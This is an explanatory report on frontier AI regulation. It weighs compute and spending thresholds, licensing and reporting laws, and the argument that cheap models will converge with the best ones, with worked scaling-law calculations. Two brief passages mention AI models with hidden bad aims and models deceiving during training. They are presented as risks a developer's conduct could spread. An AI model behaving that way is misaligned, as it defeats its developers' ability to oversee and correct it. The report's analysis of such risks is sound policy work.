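# Can small teams reach frontier AI capability, and does oversight of large developers miss them?

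## What counts as a small team, as frontier capability and as oversight of organisations

Most laws and proposals for regulating frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models, place the heaviest duties on a few large companies. In the United States, California, New York and Illinois have each passed such a law, and *Regulating the Frontier* (American Enterprise Institute, 2026) describes all three as resting on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. Such laws work only if dangerous capabilities appear first at the large companies and do not appear soon afterwards at developers too small for the laws to cover. Researchers disagree about whether that condition holds. Some of the disagreement is about evidence, but a good part of it arises because they use words like "small" and "frontier" differently.

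### How developers make a large model

A language model is a neural network whose behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights. Developers first collect and clean a very large body of text, much of it from the internet. In pretraining, they run this text through the network, which predicts each next token (a word or piece of a word), and an algorithm adjusts the weights to reduce the errors. This produces a base model, which has broad knowledge but is still unrefined. Pretraining takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 independent experts. Some developers own their chips and others rent them from cloud companies.

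Post-training then makes the base model useful. The developer may train it on examples of the desired behaviour, and usually adds reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the training procedure rewards good outputs. Sometimes people judge the outputs, but a program can often check mathematics and code. Reinforcement learning with these automated checks has become central to "reasoning" models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer.

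Post-training's share of training compute has grown. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, put pretraining's share at roughly 99 percent under the older recipe, and cited industry observers who by mid-2025 put post-training's share at 10 to 20 percent. This matters for small developers because they can post-train an existing model that another company paid to pretrain.

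Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations that go into training a model. The unit is the FLOP, one floating-point operation, such as a single addition or multiplication. For a standard language model there is a simple estimate:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

The six is the number of operations per parameter for each training token. The forward pass takes two, a multiplication and an addition. Epoch AI's *Estimating training compute of deep learning models* puts the backward pass, which works out how to adjust the weights, at about twice as many operations, or about four. OpenAI's GPT-3, released in 2020, had 175 billion parameters and trained on 300 billion tokens, which gives 6 × 175 billion × 300 billion, or 3.15 × 10^23 FLOP.

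That number is easier to grasp when converted into chips. Nvidia's A100, a common training chip of the period, has a peak speed of 312 trillion operations per second, according to AI Tower's *Compute FLOPs*. Large training runs typically achieve 30 to 50 percent of peak speed, according to Epoch AI's *Estimation*, the research group's guide to its database. At 40 percent, training GPT-3 would take about 29,000 chip-days, or a thousand A100s running for a month. xAI's Grok-3, in February 2025, was the first model that Epoch AI estimates to have passed 10^26 FLOP, more than three hundred times as much as GPT-3.

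Many recent models are "mixtures of experts", which use only part of the network for any one token, so the formula should count only their active parameters. The formula also doesn't settle whether to include failed runs or the compute used to generate artificial training data. Ball and Ramakrishnan raise both as problems for any law that depends on total compute. Where companies keep the details secret, outsiders have to guess. Epoch AI gives a 90 percent interval of a factor of ten either way for estimates it marks "likely", and about thirty either way for those it marks "speculative", including its figure for GPT-4. Errors of that size can be as large as the gap between a big developer and a small one.

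Capability also depends on algorithmic efficiency, which improves as better methods and data reduce the training compute needed to reach a given capability. Epoch AI gives the example of gpt-oss-20b, a 2025 OpenAI model that took about the same training compute as GPT-3 but does much better on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge. Researchers often account for such gains by using effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by the efficiency gain since some base date. If today's methods need a fifth of the compute that was needed at the base date, a run of 10^25 FLOP has an effective compute of 5 × 10^25 FLOP.

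A developer can avoid starting from nothing by building on an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify. The model's original developer cannot recall it after release and has no reliable way to see what people do with it.

Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model. In the broad sense, it includes continued pretraining on new text and reinforcement learning. It usually costs far less than training a new model from scratch, because someone has already paid for the original pretraining.

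Distillation means training one model on the outputs of a stronger one. It does not require access to the stronger model's weights, so an owner cannot prevent it by keeping them secret.

### Three claims inside "reaching the frontier"

The frontier is the highest level of general capability that any AI model has at a given date. This includes models that companies use internally before releasing them, or never release. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that outsiders know little about these models. A developer that matches the best public model may therefore still be well behind the best model in existence.

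People who claim that a small team can reach the frontier might mean that it can match today's best model in every domain, match the best model in one domain, such as mathematics, or match a fixed level that the best model reached some time ago. Only the first would put the team level with the leaders.

A team can match the performance of an earlier frontier model without catching up with the leading developers. Training GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million in cloud compute in 2020, and two years later the company Mosaic claimed to match its performance for a tenth of the price. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) uses this example to show how quickly training costs fall. But it also reports that the compute used to train the largest models had been doubling about every six months, or about sixteenfold over the same two years.

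The clearest single-domain case comes from a large company. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1-mini, a much smaller version of its reasoning model o1, and Ball and Ramakrishnan note that it could outperform many frontier models in coding and mathematics. This is evidence that capability in one domain can take far less compute than general capability. It doesn't show whether an outsider without OpenAI's methods and larger models could have built o1-mini.

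Regulators face the same ambiguity. Toner and Fist, reporting on a series of expert workshops, distinguish models at the cutting edge from models above some threshold of risk. A risk threshold stays fixed as the field advances, so over the years it covers models far behind the state of the art. Suppose the danger begins when a model can give a novice serious help with a biological weapon. A team that reaches that level two years after the leading developers still has a dangerous model, even though it is no longer at the frontier.

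Toner and Fist think the moving definition is more workable, mainly because it directs governments towards the models they understand least. They leave open what to do about narrow models such as the protein-structure predictor AlphaFold, whose more advanced successors could pose serious risks.

The British government's definition of frontier AI, which *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024) adopts, covers models that "match or exceed the capabilities present in today's most advanced models". The definition dates from 2023, and "today's" could mean 2023 or whenever it is read. A fixed threshold of training compute has a similar problem, because the frontier moves past it. In early 2025, 10^26 FLOP marked the frontier quite well, but Epoch AI extrapolates that about 30 models will have passed it by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by the start of 2030.

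### Small staff, small compute and rented access

For comparing developers, a small team is one with at most a tenth of the leaders' compute. Headcount is a poor substitute for this measure. If a leader's largest run uses 10^26 FLOP, a developer with a tenth of the compute can do a run of 10^25 FLOP, about thirty times what GPT-3 used. On the same assumptions as before, that takes ten thousand A100s running for three months. A few hundred people can manage such a run if they have the money or a generous cloud contract, while a university may employ far more researchers and have nothing like that hardware. So when a company with a small staff produces a strong model, the first thing to find out is how many chips it had.

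Renting chips also differs from renting a model. A developer that rents chips can train its own model and keep the weights. A company that pays for access to somebody else's model, usually through an application programming interface (API), sends requests to the owner's servers and receives answers. Its product may perform at the frontier when it launches, but the company has not gained the ability to make such a model.

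The difference is large for oversight. The owner of a model behind an API can monitor requests, refuse them or close an account, so a law that binds the owner also gives some control over its customers. Pilz and colleagues contrast this with releasing the weights, which gives up control permanently. Distillation makes the distinction somewhat less clear, because a customer can train its own model on the answers it has paid for.

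### Licensing, reporting and the choice of large developers

Organisation-targeted oversight means licensing, reporting or audit duties that apply to a developer because of its size, spending, revenue or largest training run. The trigger is the legal test that determines who is covered. A compute threshold is a trigger set at an amount of training compute, such as 10^25 or 10^26 FLOP.

Licensing requires a developer to get the government's approval before training or releasing a model. Reporting lets the developer go ahead without approval, but requires it to tell a regulator or the public such things as how much compute the model took, how it did in safety tests and what has gone wrong since.

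In 2023 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, asked the US Senate for an agency that would license the development of advanced AI, and several senators from both parties made similar proposals. *The AI Regulatory Alignment Problem* (2023), a brief from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), argued that licensing would need a dedicated agency and clear standards for testing models, which could take years to establish. The brief added that licensing might burden the developers with the least money most and leave the market to a few rich ones. Toner and Fist also judged licensing premature, but thought a registry, through which developers would report on their largest models, was close to ready.

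The American state laws that followed are reporting laws, but their details differ. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), finds that New York's RAISE Act gives developers 72 hours to report an incident, while California's deadlines depend on the incident's severity.

The idea of requiring government permission to develop advanced AI returned to the debate in 2026. Sanders and Casar, in *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, proposed pausing advanced AI development in the United States until a new federal regulator has rules and a process for reviewing models. Wilkins (2026), in *Democrats Considering Crackdown That Would Require Government Permission to Train AI Models*, describes the bill as in effect a permit system, with a threshold for "advanced" AI that officials could adjust as the technology changes. Stan (2026),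 in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, reports on a separate draft that would impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the government block unsafe models. A blocking power falls somewhere between licensing and reporting, since a government could block some models without requiring a permit for every one.

Oversight in practice may have gone further than the statutes require. In August the advocacy group ARI (2026) wrote that the Trump administration was "regularly preventing frontier model releases based on unspecified criteria". If so, large American developers already faced something like licensing, with no published rule for when it applied.

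Lawmakers have aimed at large developers partly because capability has tended to rise with training compute, so new dangers should appear first in the most expensive models. Runs of that size are also hard to hide. As Caputo (2025) explains, regulators could track the resources companies were putting into pretraining, roughly predict what the next model would be able to do, and place the burden on the firms best able to bear it. Developers can estimate their compute before a run, so they know in advance whether a threshold will apply. Ball and Ramakrishnan count five to ten firms at the American frontier, few enough for an agency short of technical staff to oversee, and a high threshold exempts start-ups.

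All of this relies on compute as a proxy for capability, and on capability as a proxy for risk. *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* warns that compute becomes a worse proxy for capability as better algorithms produce highly capable models below the threshold. Caputo sees increasing evidence that the pretraining era, on which the approach relied, is ending. How much this matters depends on what small teams can do, and there are three main views on that.

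One view is that scale limits the frontier to a few firms, so the law should cover those firms. *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson, 2025) sets out another view, that extra compute brings diminishing returns, so cheap models will come close to the best ones. Pilz and colleagues expect the leaders to stay ahead while each capability they reach spreads to others after a delay. They want governments to prepare for that spread or, for the most dangerous capabilities, try to prevent it.

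## The view that scale keeps the frontier in a few firms, so the law should cover those firms

If only a few firms can afford to build the most capable AI systems, a government can watch those firms closely and leave everyone else alone. Ball and Ramakrishnan make this argument at length in their 2025 paper for the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank. Ball co-wrote it before he joined the White House's science and technology office. He has since announced, in the Cognitive Revolution podcast episode *Dean Ball, on Joining OpenAI*, that he would build a frontier policy team at OpenAI, one of the companies his proposal would regulate.

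### From the cost of a model to the duties of a firm

Frontier systems cost hundreds of millions or billions of dollars, and according to Ball and Ramakrishnan, only a handful of American firms produce them. These facts would equally support a law covering a few expensive models. The argument for covering firms instead also depends on the premise that much of the danger comes from how a company behaves rather than from the properties of any one model.

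Suppose a developer discovers a powerful training method but guards it badly, and a foreign government steals it and uses it to build its own models. No test of the developer's models would have revealed the poor security. A company might also fail to vet an employee who then sabotages its safety systems, or quietly abolish the internal body meant to catch such failures.

Other risks from models depend on what the company does with them. A developer might never release its best model and use it to trade on financial markets. It might have a highly capable autonomous agent with no dangerous biological knowledge, and a much weaker model trained on sensitive biological data. The two might be unsafe together even if each would be fairly safe alone. Failures can also spread inside a company, for instance if it uses a model with hidden bad aims to train the next model or to watch for intruders.

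Ball and Ramakrishnan conclude that the law should place duties on the firm as a whole. Once a company qualified, the regulator could ask about its security, staff vetting, internal use and training practice, whichever model was involved.

This part of the argument is persuasive, and it holds whatever small teams prove able to do. But it gives no reason to single out large firms, since a company of twenty people can also guard its secrets badly and probably has less money to spend on protecting them. Only the premise about cost justifies limiting the duties to large firms, and Ball and Ramakrishnan largely take that premise as given.

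### The case against compute thresholds

Their main target is California's SB 1047, a 2024 bill that would have required safety plans for models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP. Legislators later added the further condition that the compute had cost at least $100 million. The threshold was a rough way to pick out the generation of models after GPT-4.

In September 2024, the month the governor vetoed the bill, OpenAI released o1-mini, a small reasoning model that beat many frontier models at mathematics and coding. Ball and Ramakrishnan think it almost certainly fell below the threshold. They cite a paper by Microsoft researchers that estimated its size at about 100 billion parameters, though they warn that this estimate could be wrong. If it is right, then at six operations per parameter per token, o1-mini would have needed about 170 trillion training tokens to reach 10^26 FLOP, more than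 500 times as many as GPT-3 was trained on. o3-mini followed a few months later and matched the full-size o1 at mathematics and coding.

Reasoning models also do better when they reason longer about a question. This takes more compute when the model runs, which a threshold on training compute doesn't include.

However, the example also weakens the wider argument, because if a fairly small training run can produce a model this strong, training cost is a weaker barrier to entry than the cost premise requires. The best reply is that o1-mini was cheap only if earlier spending is left out. OpenAI had already paid for the researchers, failed experiments and larger models that came before it, and a test based on the firm's total spending would count all of that. That reply works as long as others can't copy the result without paying for similar research. But Ball and Ramakrishnan report that basically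 all the other frontier companies, including China's DeepSeek, soon replicated the approach. Those companies were not small teams, but their replications show that the method did not stay with OpenAI.

Training compute is also hard to define, and becomes harder to define as methods change. If a deployed model keeps learning from its users, legislators would have to decide whether to count all the compute used to run it. If a company uses a regulated model to discover a more efficient design, then trains a successor that falls below the threshold, they would have to decide whether to regulate the successor too, along with any models that succeed it. States could decide differently, so the same model could be regulated in one state and exempt in another. Companies would also have a reason to keep their models just below the threshold.

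*Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) proposes seven rules for counting cost and compute, beginning with one that developers count everything a project spends. Another would exclude the cost and compute that went into existing open resources. If those resources include open-weight models, a team that fine-tuned one would count only the compute it added, so it could have a very capable model but report very little compute.

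A law that requires disclosures for each new model also has to define what counts as new. This is difficult because developers fine-tune existing models, combine them, and add scaffolding, the software that connects a model to tools and to other models. A broad definition would require a disclosure for every minor adjustment, while a narrow one would miss large changes. Ball and Ramakrishnan would instead have a covered firm report at regular intervals on any major new capability or dangerous tendency it had found in any of its systems. Between those reports, the firm would also disclose major decisions likely to bring a substantial increase in capability or risk. This reduces the problem but doesn't remove it, since somebody still has to decide what counts as "major" and "substantial".

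They also consider applying the law directly to models with dangerous properties. Researchers disagree about how to measure such properties, and the properties may emerge during training, when they are hardest to assess. Worse, a developer could stay outside the law by not looking for them.

Sexton (2026), in *What Are Frontier AI Models?*, a memo for the think tank Third Way, calls compute a workable proxy for the frontier, provided that definitions change with the technology and take capability into account. Ball and Ramakrishnan are more critical of compute as a measure, but their position is fairly close to Sexton's. They accept that law needs proxies, and they suggest as a sensible intermediate step that any firm that has trained one model above 10^26 FLOP could take on duties covering all its activities.

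### A trigger of one billion dollars

Their sample statute would apply to any person or company that spent more than $1 billion on relevant research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. The relevant work is developing models trained on broad data and meant to perform a wide range of intellectual tasks. The $1 billion figure is an example, and they say legislators could choose another amount or count only spending on compute.

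Spending has some advantages as a test of which developers the law should cover. Legislators without technical training can understand it, and the list of companies spending this much changes more slowly than the methods they use. It also covers developers with nothing on sale. *Be It Enacted*, an essay in Ball's newsletter Hyperdimensional, gives the example of Safe Superintelligence, which spends heavily on research and intends to release no product until it has built superintelligence.

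The essay accompanied a draft federal law, the *Artificial Intelligence Transparency and Innovation Act of 2025* (Ball, 2025), which set the trigger at $1 billion of spending over the preceding 36 months, an average of about $333 million a year. A company that spent $400 million every year would never meet the Carnegie trigger but would meet this one after two and a half years. But the draft counts only past spending and allows a company 120 days after its audited accounts first show that it has met the trigger. A well-funded newcomer could therefore train a strong model before it had to publish anything, whereas the Carnegie version would cover it as soon as it planned to spend the money.

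Ball and Ramakrishnan expect a spending trigger to need fewer updates than a compute threshold. That is probably true if the aim is to keep track of the leading firms, but a fixed sum may work less well than a compute threshold if the aim is to catch every model above a fixed level of danger, a weakness they don't address. Better algorithms weaken both kinds of threshold because they let a developer do more with the same compute. Cheaper chips also weaken a spending threshold because the same money buys more compute.

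Ball and Ramakrishnan support their choice by comparing how American law regulates finance and medicine. It regulates many financial companies as institutions, with different rules according to size, because their products change quickly and a failure in a bank's procedures can make a safe product dangerous overnight. It regulates medicines product by product because drug development is slow and changes little from year to year, and a drug maker's later actions usually can't make a pill that has already shipped riskier. Ball and Ramakrishnan think AI developers are more like banks, since a widely used model faces new attacks all the time and needs constant monitoring.

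The comparison fits a company that runs its model on its own servers, but it fits open-weight models less well, because the developer's later conduct does little to change the risk once people have downloaded the weights. Banking is also an imperfect precedent for exempting small firms, because although large American banks face heavier rules, even a very small one needs a charter before it can open.

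### Licensing before and after the Carnegie paper

Deciding which firms to cover doesn't settle what the law should require of them. Ball and Ramakrishnan describe requirements ranging from disclosure to the constant inspections and operating licences that nuclear plants face, and take no position on most of them. Ball's own draft law is at the mild end of this range and describes licensing as less suitable than tort law, which lets people sue those who carelessly harm them.

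*Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023), by 24 authors from AI companies, universities and research institutes, had made an influential case for the stricter approach two years earlier. It proposed that governments develop safety standards, require developers to register and report, and then find ways to enforce the standards, possibly through licences. Under a deployment licence, a developer would have to show that it had met the standards before releasing a model widely, much as a drug company needs approval for a new drug.

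They thought a licence to *develop* models might also be needed, because thieves can steal a model before release and companies can use one internally. To get the licence, a developer might have to show that it could protect its models from theft and had assessed the risks of a training run before starting it. They compared this with the special certificates that American law requires for experimental aircraft. But they thought licensing was justified only for the most dangerous activities, and warned that it could be excessive for the models of 2023. They also wanted regulators to have expert staff and workable standards before licensing began.

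One option they discussed for deciding which models to cover was a threshold of 10^26 FLOP, which they estimated would cost around $100 million or more in compute. They expected better algorithms to make models below the threshold more dangerous over time, and suggested that it could be lowered to compensate. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) instead proposes a threshold that rises so that it affects only a small number of frontier systems. It would also make access to the latest chips conditional on accepting oversight. A threshold has to rise to keep up with the frontier, but fall to stay at a fixed level of danger. No single threshold can do both, and small teams are most likely to be working in the gap between the two levels.

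Congress has considered versions of the idea. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* describes a bill from Senators Hawley and Blumenthal that would bar developers above a compute threshold from deploying a system unless they took part in a Department of Energy testing programme. The 2026 bill that Wilkins compares to a permit system would add prison sentences of up to 20 years for the worst violations.

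Meanwhile the executive branch began to act without a statute. The Center for American Progress, a think tank, describes the events in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026). An executive order of June 2 said it did not authorise mandatory licensing. Ten days later the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, which removed them from public access. On June 26 OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request, and delayed the broad launch until officials approved it in July.

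These events support one part of the case for targeting large firms, that a government can find them and make them comply quickly. They also show what happens when a government takes control before the standards that Anderljung and colleagues wanted are in place. OpenAI and Anthropic both published proposals for federal rules in 2026, and Anthropic's would have the government test models much as it certifies aircraft. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) found that OpenAI's proposal gave far more detail on overriding state law than on how to measure models, set thresholds or establish assessment bodies.

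### Evasion, and dangerous models behind the frontier

Ball and Ramakrishnan acknowledge that a developer might try to get around their proposal by splitting its research among several companies so that none of them spends $1 billion. They reply that courts and regulators have long experience with this tactic. Banking law, for example, looks at common control, and labour law can treat linked businesses as one employer. They add that an attempt would be easy to notice because so few firms are near the frontier. Ball's draft law adds together the spending of all affiliates and treats 25 percent of the votes as control.

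That is a good answer to evasion, but it doesn't help with a small developer that is truly independent and has no need to evade anything.

The other objection, which they call "perhaps more concerning", is about such developers. Dangerous capabilities might spread so widely that models well behind the frontier could help many people make biological weapons. They concede that regulating large firms may then not be enough, but argue that it would still be necessary, because the most advanced models would continue to pose their own risks, such as sophisticated deception during training, and society would still need to understand them.

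They write that "we do not have any very good answer" for how to regulate everything behind the frontier. If a manageable number of firms made the dangerous models, a second set of rules could cover those firms, but they doubt the number would stay manageable for long. Strict limits on possessing or using powerful models would threaten personal liberty and might not work without cooperation between governments. They most firmly support investing heavily in protecting critical infrastructure, partly with the help of frontier models.

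The proposal can be defended as "necessary but not sufficient" for risks that come from a leading firm's own conduct. It is worth preventing the theft of a training method or the poor supervision of an internal model even if hundreds of smaller developers exist.

For dangers that spread, the answer depends on what the law requires. Reporting can still be useful because it gives warning. Suppose a leading firm reports that its new model can help a novice make a pathogen, and smaller developers need 18 months to match it. Governments then have 18 months to prepare, for instance by making DNA suppliers screen their orders, as Anderljung and colleagues recommend. With a lag of three months, they could do very little. In June 2026 Ball himself put the commercial life of a frontier model at a few months, after which "competition emerges" (quoted in Willison 2026). This suggests that he expects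 leads to be short, but he was arguing against delays to releases and may have meant competition from other large firms, so his estimate doesn't show how quickly small teams follow.

Licensing loses more of its effect if developers outside the system can build equivalent models. A government that blocks a dangerous model at a large company then delays the harm but doesn't prevent it. Anderljung and colleagues acknowledged that their regime partly assumed highly capable models would continue to need large resources. They wrote that if millions of actors could make such models, governments might have to put more effort into regulating use and defending against attacks.

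A size-based trigger also isn't strictly necessary, since a wider rule could cover both the large firms and others. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) defines frontier AI as any general-purpose system no more than a year behind the best, which would include close followers regardless of how much they spend. Anderljung and colleagues suggested minimal requirements for releasing the weights of models trained with a tenth or a hundredth of the threshold compute. If the threshold were 10^26 FLOP, those requirements would start at 10^25 or 10^24 and would cover many small teams that train their own models, but not teams that only fine-tune someone else's.

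Ball and Ramakrishnan acknowledge in an endnote that it might be reasonable to regulate any developer whose model clearly shows highly dangerous capabilities, if legislators drafted the rule cautiously. Such a rule would apply to a small team as much as to OpenAI. But it would take effect only after somebody had demonstrated the danger, and by then the team might already have published the weights.

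## The view that cheap models will converge with the best ones

A law that covers only the largest developers rests on the assumption that their spending will keep giving them a substantial lead. In *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, Gundlach and colleagues at MIT argue that it won't, because extra compute improves an already good model less and less, while cheaper chips and better algorithms help everyone. "Meek" models are those built on a small budget. The argument doesn't depend on small teams having better ideas or on the leaders ceasing to spend.

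### A leader against a team with $1,000

Developers measure how well a language model predicts text by its loss. For each token they take the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next, and the loss is the average of the negative logarithms of those probabilities. A lower loss means better predictions. Researchers have fitted curves, called scaling laws, that relate loss to training compute. The paper uses this one:

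L = A × C^(−α) + L0

The loss, L, equals L0 + A × C^(−α), where C is training compute, A is 1,070 and α is 0.155. L0, which is 1.7, is the loss that would remain even with unlimited compute, because nobody can predict human writing perfectly. The second term is the excess loss that a developer can still remove. Because α is small, halving the excess takes about 90 times as much compute.

Two developers start with $1,000 each, enough for about 10^20 FLOP, or roughly a three-thousandth of what GPT-3 took. One never raises its budget, but each year a dollar buys 1.4 times as much computing and better algorithms make each operation worth 2.8 times as much. These gains multiply, so its effective compute grows 3.92-fold a year. The other, the leader, gets the same gains and also multiplies its spending by 3.57 a year, so its effective compute grows about 14-fold a year. The spending figure comes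 from the compute used in the largest models, which grew about fivefold a year from 2010 to 2022. Dividing that growth by 1.4 leaves the part due to spending.

If C0 is the compute they both start with, the difference in loss after t years is:

gap = A × (3.92^t × C0)^(−α) − A × (14^t × C0)^(−α)

L0 cancels out. Both developers begin with an excess loss of 0.85, and after a year they are 0.12 apart. Setting the derivative of the gap to zero gives the moment when it is largest:

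t = ln(ln 14 / ln 3.92) / (α × ln 3.57) = 0.658 / 0.197 ≈ 3.3 years

At that point the gap is about 0.20 and the leader is spending $70,000 on a model. After ten years the gap has shrunk to 0.09, with the leader spending $336 million and the other team $1,000.

The gap eventually shrinks because the leader has less and less excess loss left to remove. The leader's excess falls by about a third each year, and the fixed-budget team's by about a fifth. At first the leader's reduction is larger in absolute terms, so the gap widens. After 3.3 years the leader has 0.22 left and the fixed-budget team has 0.42, and the two are falling at the same speed. From then on the fixed-budget team improves by more each year than the leader does.

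The size of the starting budget doesn't change the 3.3 years, but it does change the starting year, when that budget could still buy a state-of-the-art model. For $1,000, the paper puts that year at 2017. Counting from GPT-2, which cost perhaps $25,000 to $50,000 in 2019, would put the peak in the early to middle 2020s. The timing also depends on α. An older scaling law with an exponent of 0.057 moves the peak to about nine years (the paper says about ten). Murray reports a peak after "roughly five years" in *The rise of smaller 'meek models' could democratize AI systems*, an article for MIT's business school, but the paper's values don't produce that figure.

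### From loss to capability

A gap of 0.20 means the leader's model gives the correct next token about 22 percent more probability on average, and a gap of 0.09 means about 9 percent more. It isn't obvious how much that matters. By the figures Gundlach and colleagues cite, GPT-3's loss was only about 15 percent lower than GPT-2's, yet Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox* describes GPT-3's text as qualitatively superior.

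The paper interprets the gap in two ways. The first is how much text an ideal observer would need to tell which model predicts better, with a 5 percent chance of being wrong. This is about 2.65 divided by the gap, or 13 tokens when the gap is at its peak and 30 after ten years. The number keeps growing, and eventually the models become almost impossible to tell apart on ordinary text. But 30 tokens is only a sentence or two, so after a decade the models are still far from converging, at least for an ideal observer.

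The other is to convert loss into scores on MMLU, the test of academic knowledge. Scores follow an S-shaped curve, so the two developers start close together, move apart and then converge. When a task requires several correct answers in a row, the leader's advantage lasts longer but is smaller at its peak. The peak is smaller partly because no model in the sample scored above 80 percent, so the fitted curve stops there and limits the success rate on a five-step task to 0.8^5, or 33 percent.

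The paper also compares real models, setting the best ones priced between $0.50 and $1 per million tokens against the best at any price. On MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the test, the gap closed very quickly. This supports a separate part of the paper's theory, about what a user with a fixed budget can run. A tenfold fall in running costs lets the user run a model ten times larger, which corresponds to about a hundred times as much training compute. But someone else has to train that model first. The result is therefore good news for customers, but it is little evidence about whether a small developer could have trained the lower-priced models.

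The evidence is much weaker for developers. Gundlach and colleagues had no good estimates of training compute, so they used the number of parameters instead. Companies publish that number only for open models, and it is a poor guide to compute when a developer trains a small model on unusually large amounts of text. They call the result inconclusive, but if anything, the gap between small models and the best ones looked constant or growing. They estimate that 7-billion-parameter models were state of the art around 2023, which would put the gap's peak around 2027, so this result doesn't refute the theory. But no one has yet observed the predicted narrowing, and the largest gap in their price data came in 2023 and 2024, earlier than the training model predicts.

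They also explain where the theory might fail. The theory describes models that learn to predict a fixed body of human text, so there is less left to learn as the models improve. Reinforcement learning and artificial training data change what a model learns from, and might teach skills that no human text contains. The researchers say they are uncertain about these cases, which is a serious limitation now that reinforcement learning is central to frontier models. A tiny difference in average loss can also hide a large difference in one ability. Few tokens in ordinary text depend on arithmetic, but a model must learn the rules of arithmetic to predict them well. In competitive settings, a small advantage may be enough to win nearly every time, as in a running race.

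### Measures with a ceiling and measures without one

A year later, three of the same researchers and two colleagues revised the conclusion. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) showed that whether small teams catch up can depend entirely on how one measures performance.

Suppose P(C) is a measure of performance that never falls as effective compute C rises. They call the measure "meek" if the gap between two developers eventually vanishes even though one's compute grows exponentially faster:

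P(b^t × C0) − P(a^t × C0) → 0, for every b > a > 1 and every starting point C0

A measure is called "meek" if the gap between two developers closes in the long run, and "mighty" if it doesn't. Any measure with a best possible value is meek, because both developers approach that value and the leader can only get there sooner. Test scores out of 100 are therefore certain to converge in the long run, and so is loss, which can't fall below a minimum, L0.

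An unbounded measure is meek only if it grows more slowly than log log C, meaning that P(C) / log log C tends to zero. The logarithm of b^t × C0 is t log b + log C0, so after many years the ratio between the two developers' logarithms settles at log b / log a. Taking a second logarithm turns that fixed ratio into a fixed difference. The leader would therefore keep a constant lead on a measure that grew exactly like log log C, while the gap closes on any measure that grows more slowly. As a regularity condition, the theorem also requires that the measure's rate of growth relative to log log C eventually stop switching between rising and falling, which excludes measures that alternate endlessly between bursts and plateaus.

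Very few useful unbounded measures could grow that slowly. When compute increases a millionfold, from 10^20 to 10^26 FLOP, log log C (with natural logarithms) rises only from 3.83 to 4.09. In practice, convergence usually depends on whether the measure has a ceiling.

Fogelson and colleagues illustrate the choice with two software engineers who use AI to write code. One checks the work every few hours and wants as few mistakes as possible in each interval. Success can't exceed 100 percent, so this engineer will gradually stop noticing the difference between an expensive model and a cheap one. The other wants to hand over the longest task the model can finish with a tolerable risk of failure. Task length has no upper limit, so this engineer keeps benefiting from larger models.

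Both engineers may be looking at the same error rate. If an answer takes T tokens and they all have to be right, the error rate is roughly the excess loss times T, as long as both are small. Both developers' error rates fall towards zero, and so does the difference between them. But engineers often describe reliability by its "number of nines", where 90 percent accuracy is one nine and 99 percent is two. The number of nines is log10(1/error rate), which has no upper limit and rises in proportion to log C. With α at 0.155, each extra nine takes about 2.8 million times as much effective compute. At the growth rates in the 2025 paper, the leader gains a nine about every 5.6 years and the fixed-budget team gains one about every 10.9 years, so the leader's advantage in nines keeps growing.

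Longer tasks turn this into a practical difference. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, show that if a model gets each step right with probability p, the number of steps it can complete with a probability of success s is:

H = ln(s) / ln(p)

A model that gets each step right 99 percent of the time has an even chance of completing a task of 69 steps, and raising its accuracy to 99.9 percent extends that to 693 steps. The table applies this calculation to the two developers, assuming that both start with an error rate of 10 percent per step.

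| Years | Error per step, fixed budget | Error per step, leader | Difference in percentage points | Steps at even odds, fixed budget | Steps at even odds, leader |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 10% | 0 | 7 | 7 |
| 3.3 | 4.9% | 2.6% | 2.4 | 14 | 27 |
| 10 | 1.2% | 0.17% | 1.0 | 57 | 414 |
| 20 | 0.14% | 0.003% | 0.14 | 478 | about 24,700 |

After twenty years, the two models would score almost the same on a test of single steps, but one could complete tasks about fifty times as long as the other could.

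The formula assumes that each step is equally likely to fail and that a model never corrects its mistakes. Neither assumption is quite true, so Sinha and colleagues also ran an experiment. They gave models a list of words, each with a number attached, and asked them to keep a running total as new words came in. Nearly all the models got the first step right, but the larger ones stayed accurate for many more turns. Seeing their own earlier errors made models more likely to err again, except for models that reasoned before answering. The experiment included at most four sizes in each model family, too few to establish a scaling law, but it shows that models with near-perfect scores on short tasks can differ greatly on long ones.

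Evidence from real software tasks supports the same conclusion. The evaluation group METR measures a model's "time horizon", the length of task it completes half the time, based on how long the task takes people. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, note that this horizon has grown exponentially since 2019, along with compute. Fogelson and colleagues assume that the leader's horizon doubles every seven months and that the fixed-budget team follows the same path at about 55 percent of the speed, doubling its horizon about every 13 months. They describe these as stylised estimates, not forecasts. On these estimates, the gap in task length keeps widening, while the gap in success on a four-minute task grows and then disappears.

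Neither kind of measure is right for every purpose. Chess engines can keep getting stronger, but a cheap smartphone already beats the world champion, so someone who only wants to beat people doesn't need a better engine. Raffel makes a similar point about everyday use in *When will language models be good enough?*, doubting that a model needs to settle open mathematical conjectures to supply a taco recipe.

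### Whether small teams get the same gains

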